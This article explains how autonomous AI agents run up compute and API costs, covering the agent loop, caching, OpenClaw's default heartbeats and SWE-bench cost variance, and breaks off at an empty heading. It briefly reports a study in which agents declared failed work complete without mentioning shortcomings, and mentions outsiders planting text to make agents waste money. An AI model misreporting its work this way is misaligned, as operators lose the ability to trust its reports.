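# Unintended compute and spending by autonomous AI agents: designed and emergent use, detection and limits

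## How an agent's costs arise and what counts as designed or emergent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a cloud account, without a person approving each step. Every step costs money. The provider (the company that supplies the model) charges for the text the model reads and writes, cloud companies charge for machines and storage, and other firms charge for any paid service the agent uses. The bill goes to the operator, the person or organisation that set up the agent. Unintended compute and spending is the part of that bill the operator did not intend.

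With a chatbot, the user decides after each answer whether to ask for more. An agent can issue hundreds of its own instructions within one task, as Goldstuck notes in *AWS re:Invent*, an account of the December 2026 conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said there that customers had paused promising agent projects because they could not be confident about the cost. Operators usually learn the cost only when the task is over. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of two common complaints about the pricing of coding agents. The other is that failed tasks also cost money.

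### The agent loop

Codex CLI, for example, is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by one of its engineers, describes how it works. The program first assembles a context, which is all the text that the model will receive. The context contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, rules about which files the agent may touch, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. Codex sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the request and the result to the end of the context, and calls the model again with everything so far. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. A run is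 everything the agent does for one task, so it includes every repetition of this loop.

Most of what follows about cost comes from two features of the loop. First, Codex resends the whole history with each call, so a file the agent opened on the third call is still part of the input on the ninetieth. Second, the basic design has no fixed number of rounds, so the loop runs until the model's output ends it, unless the operator interrupts it or sets limits.

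### Tokens, prices and caching

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and price input and output separately. Output costs more per token because the model generates it one token at a time. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, a model for coding and agents released on December 1, 2026, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 and $20 for the same amounts with Claude Opus 5.5, a model for similar work.

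Providers offer a discount on repeated input, called prompt caching. The provider stores the result of processing the beginning of a prompt, and when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, it reuses that result and charges less. Prompt caching suits agents well. When Codex adds a tool result and calls the model again, the new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the old context, which Bolin describes as a deliberate choice.

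Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reading from the cache on most of its models, and less on the newest (a twentieth on Opus 5.5, a fortieth on Fable 5.2). Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal input price for an hour.

### How input grows over a run

Suppose the context holds B tokens at the start, and each call adds d more (the model's own output plus the tool result). The first call sends B tokens, the second B + d, the third B + 2d, and call number k sends B + (k − 1)d. Over n calls, the starting context accounts for nB tokens. The additions come to d times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), and that sum equals n(n − 1)/2. So:

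**total input = nB + dn(n − 1)/2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. For example, if an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per call, then over 100 calls the starting context contributes 2 million input tokens and the additions contribute 9.9 million, for a total of 11.9 million. The context on the last call is 218,000 tokens long, so the operator pays for about 55 times that much input.

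At Ergo's prices, the input costs $11.90. If the model writes 500 tokens on each call, the output is 50,000 tokens and costs $0.15. The run costs $12.05, nearly all of it for rereading.

With caching, at Anthropic's usual multipliers on Ergo's base price, the run costs $1.59. The first call writes 20,000 tokens to the cache and each of the other 99 writes its 2,000 new tokens, for a total of 218,000 tokens at $1.25 per million, or 27 cents. The remaining 11,682,000 input tokens are cache reads at 10 cents per million, or $1.17. Output adds 15 cents. Amazon's own price for cached input on Ergo is lower, at 3 cents per million tokens according to Business Today. The table gives the cost of the same run under three sets of prices; the second row assumes that Amazon adds no surcharge for writing to the cache.

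| Prices | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo, with Anthropic's usual cache multipliers | $12.05 | $1.59 |
| Ergo, with Amazon's own cached-input price | $12.05 | $0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $48.60 | $4.43 |

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) reconstructed the costs of 600 published coding-agent runs, in four groups that paired two models with two agent programs. The median run in each group took between 60 and 134 calls, so the worked example's hundred calls are ordinary. Its 2,000 tokens per call are somewhat high, since the median tool result was under 300 tokens in every group. With 1,000 tokens per call, the example's total drops from 11.9 million to 6.95 million tokens. In Kumar's simulation, 98.6% of input came from the cache, compared with 98.2% in the example, and ignoring the cache overstated the cost of the runs by a factor of about seven on average.

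That simulation assumes a cache that works almost perfectly. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services, measured savings of 41% to 80%, so the simulation's 87% saving is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

The number of calls affects the total more than the size of each addition does. In the example, halving the size of each addition reduces the total to 6.95 million tokens, while halving the number of calls reduces it to 3.45 million. Doubling the calls to 200 raises it to 43.8 million. Kumar also found that, across the 600 runs, the number of calls explained 84% of the variance in cost (measured on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. This is an association, and Kumar does not show that an agent could make fewer calls and still succeed as often.

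Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of calls. With Anthropic's multipliers, the 200-call run costs $5.16, more than three times as much as the 100-call run. Limiting the context slows this growth. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares an agent that resends everything with one that keeps its context within a fixed budget, so that its total input grows only in proportion to the number of calls. With 500 tokens added per turn and a budget of 4,000, resending everything takes about 6 times as much input at 100 turns and 13 times as much at 200. Codex takes a similar approach, replacing the context with a shorter version when it passes a set length, a step that Bolin calls compaction. This length is a setting, and it affects what an operator pays even if they have never looked at it.

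The cache also fails in ways that are easy to miss. The match must be exact from the first token, so any change near the beginning of the context forces the provider to process everything after it again. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that cache reuse drops to 1% or lower in agents that rearrange their context on every call. Stored text also expires after a set time. According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, this is five minutes for many models on its service, and the timer resets at each successful reuse. AWS does not guarantee reuse even within that time.

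Suppose that just before call 51 the agent runs software tests that take six minutes. The context now holds 120,000 tokens, and storing it all in the cache again costs 15 cents at the example's prices, compared with about 1.4 cents for the input of an ordinary call. If every call followed such a pause, the whole run would cost about $15, more than without caching. Pauses of this length are normal for an agent that runs on a heartbeat, a scheduled model call that checks whether anything needs doing.

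### Costs outside the model

Token counts leave out part of the bill, as Liu and Li (2026) point out in their survey of research on agent costs, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. Tools carry their own fees. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so an agent that searched once on each of its 100 calls would add a dollar to a $1.59 run. The search results also enter the context, adding input-token charges to each later call. A container (a small isolated computer in which the agent can run code) costs 5 cents an hour once an organisation has used its 1,550 free hours for the month. Anthropic also hosts whole agents for 8 cents per hour of running time, plus the cost of tokens.

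Storage and record-keeping can cost more than the model. AWS estimates that an AI application handling 100 interactions a day costs $6.10 a month for the model and $10.89 for everything else. The largest item is $7.23 for logs, which are kept in a detailed mode meant for experimentation.

These charges do not follow the growth formula, and some continue after the loop stops. Anthropic's hosting fee ends when the session goes idle, but a virtual machine that an agent has rented from a cloud company normally costs money by the hour until someone shuts it down.

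### Designed, emergent and induced use

Designed use is consumption that follows from a setting, a default or an instruction, and that someone could predict from them before the run. Emergent use is consumption that arises from an agent's choices during the run, or from several agents interacting, without any setting or instruction calling for it. Induced use is consumption that an outsider causes at the operator's expense, for example by planting text that leads the agent to do long, unnecessary work. These are working terms, not standard ones.

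An agent's use of compute or money is designed if someone could have worked out the spending from the settings and instructions before the run, and emergent if not. This classification doesn't depend on what the operator knew or wanted, which matters because designed use and the use an operator intended are often different.

Declaring Anthropic's tools for operating a web browser with their default contents adds about 6,600 input tokens to every request. Over 100 calls, that is 660,000 tokens, which cost 66 cents at Ergo's input price without caching. Anthropic publishes the figure and lets developers count a request's tokens in advance, so this is designed use by any reasonable reading. But the person who pays may never have seen the figure, often because they installed a finished agent whose maker had already chosen the tools, the model and the schedule. Anthropic's published rules also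 charge for container time when a request includes files, even if the agent never uses the container, because the files load in advance. This charge is designed too, though an operator could easily mistake it for a fault in the agent.

Spending can also be intended without being predictable in detail. For example, someone who sets aside $50 for an open-ended research task intends to spend the money, although no one can predict which calls and searches it will pay for.

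An operator can know B and the prices in the formula before a run, but in an ordinary coding task n and d depend on what the agent does, so the cost can't be worked out exactly from the settings. Asking the agent for an estimate helps only a little, since Bai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.39 between the token use that models predicted for themselves and their actual use. A cap of 100 calls limits n but doesn't predict it, because a run could stop after 20 calls or use all 100 under the same settings. A schedule, by contrast, fixes the number of calls per day. It therefore seems fair to count spending as designed when the settings give its rate or rough size, and to treat what the agent adds beyond that as emergent.

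Some cases are mixed, and some fit none of the three definitions well. An early version of Codex's support for MCP, a standard through which outside programs offer tools to an agent, had a bug that made it list the tools in an inconsistent order. This changed the beginning of the context between calls, so the cache missed. An operator could not have discovered this from any setting, so the extra cost fails the test for designed use, but no agent chose it either. *Silent and Costly* (2026) studies this family of faults, in which developers have built caching into an agent incorrectly. An outside MCP server can also cause cache misses by changing its list of tools in the middle of a run. Bolin warns that this can be expensive. It looks more like induced use, though whoever runs the server need not mean any harm.

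The same event can also be designed, emergent or induced, depending on what caused it. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. If the agent in the worked example fetches such a paper on its tenth call, the text stays in the context for the remaining 90 calls and adds 11.25 million input tokens, nearly doubling the run's total. The use is designed if the operator's instructions named the paper, emergent if the agent found the paper and chose to read it, and induced if a stranger put the file there to waste the operator's money. Anthropic's setting that caps how much text a fetch can bring in would have reduced the bill in all three cases.

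## OpenClaw: costs set by default schedules and files read on every turn

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs continuously on the operator's computer or a rented server, takes messages through apps such as Telegram and Discord, and can run commands, browse the web and send email. Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to the United Nations University article *the lobster in the machine*.

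OpenClaw is free to use, but the operator pays for every call to the model. Much of that bill comes from two defaults. OpenClaw sends a set of files to the model on every turn (a message or wake-up, plus the agent's work on it), and it wakes the agent every 30 minutes even if no one has written to it. This is designed use, because anyone who knew both defaults could have estimated the cost beforehand. Even so, operators complained that their token budgets were being used up for no reason they could see, and GraphScope's *OpenClaw Users* (2026) traced this to the wake-ups.

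### What OpenClaw sends to the model

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the configuration as of February 2026. They ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail, in one case by drawing agents into a loop. Each agent had a folder of text files that configured it. AGENTS.md held its operating instructions, SOUL.md its persona and limits, IDENTITY.md its name, USER.md facts about its owner and TOOLS.md notes on local tools. MEMORY.md held facts and decisions to keep for the long term, and HEARTBEAT.md held a checklist for the wake-ups. OpenClaw copied all of these files into the context on every turn, including the wake-up checklist when a user had only asked a question, but it left MEMORY.md out of group conversations.

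The current version limits each file read on every turn to 20,000 characters, and all of them together to 60,000, according to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*. At about four characters per token, these files can use up to 15,000 tokens per turn, not counting the tool list, skill descriptions and conversation.

These files are part of the starting context, B, in the previous section's formula. B was fixed there, but an OpenClaw agent can change it by editing its own files, including its instructions. If the agent adds 1,000 tokens to MEMORY.md, OpenClaw sends them again with every private turn until someone removes them. OpenClaw's *System prompt* therefore advises operators to keep MEMORY.md short and leave details in daily notes, which the agent opens only when needed. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) names the reloading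 of files and history as a key reason simple requests become expensive, even when no attacker is trying to raise the bill.

The conversation history can grow much larger than the files. A coding agent's history normally ends with the task, but OpenClaw keeps a main session that continues from day to day, so each new question is added to the same history.

Like Codex, OpenClaw uses compaction, which summarises older messages when a session nears the model's context limit. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes this as on and silent by default. Just before compacting, OpenClaw can run an extra turn in which the agent saves important facts to its files. Both steps use the agent's main model unless the operator chooses another, so compaction itself adds to the cost.

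Compaction keeps a conversation within the model's token limit, but it does little to limit its cost because the limits are now so high. OpenClaw caps OpenAI's recent models at 272,000 tokens by default because OpenAI charges more for the whole request above that length. It allows a million tokens for recent Claude 4 models such as Opus 4.8. Unless it resets, a session can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens without triggering compaction. An operator can trigger compaction sooner by typing a command or setting a maximum size for the stored conversation.

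### Heartbeats and cron jobs

An OpenClaw heartbeat is an ordinary agent turn started by a timer instead of a person. In the version that Shapira and colleagues studied, OpenClaw prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through its checklist and report anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed all-clear code, which OpenClaw discarded without showing anyone. The turn ran in the main session, so the model received the whole conversation even when it returned only that code.

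OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* still gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for operators who connect through an Anthropic login. Heartbeats still run in the main session, day and night. The checklist has moved to a separate note that OpenClaw sends only with heartbeats. OpenClaw skips a heartbeat if the agent is busy, if OpenClaw has no private address at which to reach the operator, or if the checklist exists but is empty. If there is no checklist, the heartbeat runs and the model decides what to do.

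OpenClaw's other way of acting on a timer is the cron job, named after a long-established Unix scheduler. Cron jobs run at exact times, such as 7 a.m. every day, and can run in an isolated session, which starts without the conversation's history. Each run creates a task record, but heartbeats never do, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*.

An isolated job starts without the conversation history but still loads the files. *The $150/Day Wake-Up Call* describes an operator whose isolated jobs each began with a prompt of about 54,000 tokens, which cost about 20 cents before the agent did any work. One job checked the weather every ten minutes, which at that price comes to about $29 a day. The operator discovered the spending when Anthropic's dashboard showed $150 for a single day. The agent narrates the account, so it is weak evidence for the exact figures, but 20 cents is the right price for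 writing 54,000 tokens to the cache at a base input price of $3 per million.

### What an idle agent costs

Suppose that the files, tool descriptions and history come to 30,000 tokens, and that nothing happens all day. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 a day, and each one sends all 30,000 tokens:

**48 × 30,000 = 1.44 million input tokens a day**

**1.44 million × 30 = 43.2 million input tokens in 30 days**

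The month costs $172.80 without caching, at the $4 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. The total rises in proportion to the size of the context. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

| Context per heartbeat | Input tokens per day | Input tokens in 30 days | 30 days on Opus 5.5, without caching |
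|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (fresh session) | 240,000 | 7.2 million | $28.80 |
| 30,000 (worked example) | 1.44 million | 43.2 million | $172.80 |
| 100,000 (full history) | 4.8 million | 144 million | $576.00 |

These rows assume that the history stays the same length. If conversations add 10,000 tokens a day to the session and no compaction or reset shortens it, the context reaches 320,000 tokens on the thirtieth day. The month's heartbeats then use 252 million input tokens, nearly six times as many as in the idle example, even though the schedule is the same. If the session held 900,000 tokens, which is possible with a million-token limit, the heartbeats would use 43.2 million tokens a day.

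Caching can raise or lower these costs. Anthropic's five-minute cache always expires before the next half-hourly heartbeat, so each heartbeat incurs the surcharge for storing the context again, and the idle month costs $216 instead of $172.80. With the one-hour cache, each heartbeat reads the stored context at a twentieth of the normal price and renews it for another hour, so the month costs about $9.

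OpenClaw suggests using heartbeats to keep the longer cache from expiring. This can save money on Opus 5.5. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 16 heartbeats over an eight-hour night cost 32 cents in cache reads, while storing the history again for an hour in the morning costs 80 cents. But an agent that edits its own MEMORY.md loses much of this saving, because it changes text near the beginning of the context.

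### Bills that operators reported

The best-known heartbeat bill belongs to Benjamin De Kraker, a technology enthusiast who posted about it on X. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* reported in February 2026 that each heartbeat sent about 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus and cost about 75 cents. About 25 heartbeats ran overnight, for $18.75, in effect to check whether it was daytime yet. A week of such heartbeats would cost about $250. The price works out to $6.25 per million tokens, which matches a $5 input price plus the surcharge for the five-minute cache. De Kraker may therefore have paid every half hour to store text that expired before it was reused.

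A similar history can cost far less. *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* describes a main session of about 138,000 tokens, where 21 responses used 2.4 million tokens and cost $1.29, or about 6 cents each. The price per token was less than a tenth of De Kraker's. The operator checked the cause by stopping the heartbeat. The heartbeat's charges had reached $2.17 in a few hours, and after the stop they came to 4 cents and did not change again.

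A heartbeat costs more when the agent finds something to do than when it is idle. Notebookcheck also cites Reddit users who paid $8 every 30 minutes, over $380 a day, for agents that read new posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The schedule sets how often these agents check Moltbook, but the amount they read depends on what other agents have posted.

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* mentions people who spent $20 overnight because of a "misconfigured heartbeat", possibly a reference to De Kraker's case. "Misconfigured" is misleading because OpenClaw runs a heartbeat in the main session every half hour by default. An operator with an equally long history who had changed nothing would have spent about as much.

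Some operators had no reason to notice extra heartbeats, because Anthropic's $20-a-month subscriptions in effect let heavy OpenClaw users run expensive models at a flat price. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Anthropic ended this arrangement in April 2026 and required those users to pay by usage. After that, an agent on an unchanged schedule could start adding to its operator's bill.

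### The case for waking by default

The model runs only when something calls it, so the agent needs a trigger such as the heartbeat to warn its operator, unprompted, about an urgent email or a meeting that has moved. Reece (2026) describes the heartbeat as new and similar to ChatGPT Pulse, OpenAI's feature for unprompted daily updates, but much more powerful. Sending the full history is also useful because it lets the agent connect this morning's email with something the operator mentioned yesterday.

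OpenClaw's current defaults don't fit this argument very well. The standard heartbeat prompt tells the agent to follow its checklist and not to infer tasks from old conversations, so that a new installation stays quiet. Operators who want regular inbox or calendar checks must schedule them as separate jobs. An operator with no checklist or scheduled jobs pays for heartbeats in which the agent has almost nothing to find.

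Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal on their own. The agents asked people for instructions instead, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, which may partly explain this, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed the setup.

A framework can offer heartbeats without turning them on by default. In Clawdis, an early version of OpenClaw, they stayed off until the operator set an interval. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that users of its Hermes agent start a heartbeat by typing a command that contains the interval and the instruction. Hermes also sends the full conversation each time, so its heartbeats are not inherently cheaper, but the user has explicitly set how often they run.

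### Settings and documentation

OpenClaw operators can keep heartbeats and pay much less for them. The isolatedSession setting starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, which reduces token use per heartbeat from about 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. It is off by default. De Kraker could not have used it, because the developers did not add it until March 14, 2026, according to a change note in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026). The lightContext setting leaves out the workspace files. Operators can also choose a cheaper model, a longer interval or fixed active hours.

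Some of these controls have gaps or side effects. Setting the interval to zero stops the schedule, but other events, such as the end of a background command, can still wake the agent. Turning off only the alerts hides the messages but doesn't stop the model calls. If a heartbeat switches the main session to a small, cheap model, that model can still be in use when the next real message arrives, and the session's history may be too long for it.

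The documentation covers all of this and states that shorter intervals use more tokens. But its list of files that OpenClaw sends on every turn once omitted MEMORY.md, and a change note for OpenClaw's *token use* records that users had concluded that memory files used no tokens until the agent opened them. Even people who work closely with the program describe it differently. Bau Lab's page *OpenClaw AI Agents* lists only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md as files sent automatically on every turn, while *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from the same laboratory, lists the whole set.

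Even with accurate documentation, the operator would have to find out how long the history currently is, and OpenClaw's interface gives few hints. Its web chat hides heartbeat prompts and all-clear replies. The live counter shows only output tokens, but nearly all of a heartbeat's cost comes from input. The operator can check context and cost with commands, but has to think of using them. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking the provider's dashboard weekly, but De Kraker's heartbeats would have cost about $250 in a week.

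Until at least July 2026, OpenClaw did not deliver heartbeat messages to anyone by default. It now sends them to the operator, and the first alert explains the periodic checks. This helps, but an agent that never finds anything never sends an alert, so the operators whose heartbeats achieve the least never receive the explanation. OpenClaw already stores the heartbeat interval, the context length and, for most models, the price, so it could show a daily cost estimate before the first heartbeat runs.

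## Coding agents on SWE-bench: how much spending varies on the same task

When an operator gives a coding agent a specific task, nobody knows how many calls it will take, unlike the known number an idle agent makes on OpenClaw's default schedule. Bai and colleagues measured how much the cost varies as a result. They used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a common test in which an agent must resolve a real issue in an open-source project and hidden tests check the fix. Eight models each attempted every problem four times, for 16,000 runs in total, using OpenHands, an open-source framework that lets a model edit files and run commands.

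The eight models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. All now have successors, so the token counts are dated. Newer studies have tested some of the findings on later models, confirming some and complicating others.

### Where the tokens go

A SWE-bench task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning problem about code, which a model answers once without tools, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the difference was input tokens. Growth with the square of the number of calls is enough to produce such multiples, though Bai and colleagues call the growth of input exponential.

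Input tokens also far outnumber output tokens in everyday work. At the software company JetBrains, the median call to a coding agent used about 400 times as many input tokens as output tokens, according to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026). *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) confirmed in separate experiments that most tokens are input and that token use varies a lot between runs of the same task.

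Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases. Exploring the code took 30% of the rounds, fixing it took 34%, validation took 17%, and setup and the closing checks took about 10% each. In every phase, text read from the provider's cache accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars, even though each output token cost far more than each cached one. They also traced one run of 31 rounds on a bug in an astronomy library. The cost of rereading cached text rose gradually, and the expensive rounds were those in which the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a script.

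Output can also account for more of the cost than input. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, recorded 2,700 runs of a newer model, Kimi K3. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because the cache supplied nearly all of the input at a low price. An operator with these costs would save little by trimming the context and much more by getting the agent to finish in fewer turns. Smékal warns that the split depends on prices and caching, so it can't be applied to other models.

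### How far apart two runs can be

Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each of 500 problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Problems that were expensive on average varied more from run to run. The largest difference in total tokens between runs of the same task was about 30-fold. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, a summary from the Stanford lab where several of the authors work, gives only the 30-fold figure. It is correct, but readers who see it alone will expect costs to vary much more than they usually do.

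Smékal gave one model, Kimi K3, twelve different descriptions of each of five SWE-bench tasks. The fullest description was a specification in eight sections, including a user story (a short account of what the user needs and why), test scenarios, edge cases and requirements. Others left out one section or most of them. One description contained only the output of the failing test. Another gave the solution, and Smékal used that description as a check and left it out of the comparisons. The model worked from each description at three levels of thinking effort, a setting for how much it reasons before it acts, with 15 reruns of every combination.

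Cutting the full specification down to the user story's plain prose raised spending by 29.7%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five tasks. The 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%, and a 95% interval would just include zero. Spending rose by 13% to 24% on four tasks and by 115% on the fifth, so the average doesn't describe any of them well. Longer descriptions weren't better simply because they were longer. Removing the edge cases, the assumptions or the formal requirements made no measurable difference, while removing the concrete test scenarios increased the agent's turns by 7%. At low thinking effort, the agent spent the least on four of the five tasks when the description was just the test output.

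Spending on the same task also varies with how the code is written. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes tests on codebases rewritten to look different but behave exactly the same. On SWE-bench Verified, costs rose for all eight combinations of agent program and model, by 4.5% to 25.4%.

None of Smékal's descriptions made the cost more predictable. When the agent repeated a task with the same description and effort, the costs spread by a factor of 1.34. That factor stayed between 1.29 and 1.40 whatever the description contained.

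The 1.34 looks much smaller than the 2 that Bai and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Smékal's is a geometric standard deviation. If a typical run costs 50 cents, roughly two-thirds of the runs cost between 37 and 67 cents (50 divided by 1.34, and 50 multiplied by 1.34). The other figure compares the two extremes of a set of four. To convert one into the other, suppose that the logarithm of the cost follows a normal distribution. The highest and lowest of four draws from a normal distribution lie 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so the typical ratio is:

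**1.34^2.06 ≈ 1.8**

The studies therefore agree quite well about ordinary runs.

| Study | What it compares | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Most and least expensive of four runs, average | about 2 |
| Smékal | The same comparison, converted from the spread below | about 1.8 |
| Smékal | Geometric standard deviation of 15 reruns, median | 1.34 |
| Bai and colleagues | Largest difference found on any task | about 30 |

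The factor of 30 needs another explanation, because on Smékal's scale it is a gap of more than 11 standard deviations. That would practically never happen by chance, even among the 4,000 sets of four runs that Bai and colleagues collected. Some runs must have gone in a fundamentally different way. Such runs were unlikely in Smékal's experiment, because Kimi K3 solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time, and every run ended at 120 turns or $4 at the latest. Taking the median also hides any settings with an unusually wide spread. Some of the extreme ratios may also come from an agent that gave up almost at once, since a very cheap run raises the ratio as much as a very expensive one does.

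*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that token use on one task can still differ more than tenfold in later models. The paper draws on 11,712 runs from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on coding, search and question-answering tasks.

### What the expensive runs do

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and compared how often they succeeded. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often. On problems that every model solved, about half of the file views and edits were repeats for the models with the most file activity.

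The cheapest run may sometimes stop before the agent has explored the code enough, so a little more work helps. Beyond that point, the extra cost probably comes mostly from the agent struggling with the task. An agent that has misunderstood the bug edits a file, sees a test fail, then reopens the file and edits it again. Each reopening adds another copy of the file to the context.

High cost may be a symptom of a run that was already going wrong. The study was observational, so it doesn't establish whether spending more makes an agent less accurate. Some of the expensive runs do end in a correct fix, so an operator who cut off the more expensive half of all runs would lose those fixes.

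On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved. Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer predicted token use poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

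### Stopping too late and stopping too early

All eight models failed on 100 of the problems, and they generally used more tokens on these than on the problems they all solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying.

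Some of that increase was probably reasonable, because the two groups contain different problems and a hard bug takes more reading than an easy one, whether or not the agent succeeds. None of the tasks was impossible, since human developers had fixed all of them.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it covers tasks that agents couldn't complete with the tools available. Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. A program can also detect signs of failure while the agent is still working. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. Stopping the runs it flagged saved 15% to 20% of the tokens, with a target of no more than 5% false alarms.

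Current models working on longer jobs often make the opposite mistake and stop too early. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each with a time budget of two to four hours. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time. In about half of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete without mentioning any shortcoming, and in another quarter it listed what was still broken but stopped anyway.

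Zeng and colleagues found that successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same step took about equally long. This goes against the idea that failure in itself makes a run expensive, but they measured hours rather than tokens, and their tasks were much larger than a SWE-bench issue. The safest conclusion seems to be that agents are bad at judging when their work is done, which can lead to overspending or unfinished work, depending on the model and the task.

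Agents also keep spending tokens after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of a run and later ran the hidden tests on each version to find when the agent first had a correct fix. The agent had no way of knowing this during the run. In successful runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps. The median share of steps taken after the problem was solved was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. The share of tokens used after that point is probably higher, because later steps resend a longer context.

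In most of these extra steps, the agent ran tests, wrote new ones or reread code. Some of this checking was justified, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and a developer would usually want it to check its fix. But Cim and colleagues also found that in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent went on to break it and submitted code that failed, so the operator paid for extra steps that made the result worse.

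### Estimating the cost beforehand

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own token use. The same agent had the same tools and could inspect the codebase and run commands, but it had to return a token estimate for each stage of the work instead of a fix. Each model made three predictions per problem.

The highest correlation, the 0.39 mentioned earlier, was for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens, and it accounts for about 15% of the variance. For input tokens, which make up nearly all of the total, the highest was Kimi K2's 0.38. Every model also underestimated its token use, and the input estimates stayed small even when actual use reached millions of tokens. The researchers had shown the models a worked example, which might have anchored the estimates, but removing it for two of the models made the underestimates worse. Part of the bias may come from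 the models expecting too few calls, since input grows faster than the number of calls.

GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on its estimate, but Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the task's cost on theirs. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of the study, told Smith that this inability to predict is the main obstacle to charging for an agent's results instead of its tokens.

Newer models' estimates of their token use are still somewhat informative but much too confident. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for a range that should contain the actual use 90% of the time, but the ranges given before a run contained it only 53% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were off by 164,000 tokens on average, compared with 193,000 for always guessing the median of earlier tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a separate forecasting program on recorded runs. Before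 a run started, it was no better on average than the best rival method, but once the agent had completed some calls, its error was 28% lower than theirs. This suggests that much of the information needed to predict token use is not available before a run.

An operator can also run the task once to estimate what later runs will cost. Smékal used one run at low thinking effort, which cost 11 cents, to predict what the same task would cost with other descriptions and at higher effort. The median error dropped from 161% to 36%, and the correlation with the cost of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72. That is well above 0.39, but the comparison overstates how well the method predicts, because Smékal's five tasks ranged from about 11 cents to $1.16 and a single run is enough to tell a cheap task from an expensive one. The method makes more sense for jobs that an agent repeats every night, since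 someone who needs a bug fixed once will usually have the fix after the trial run.

### A task without an amount

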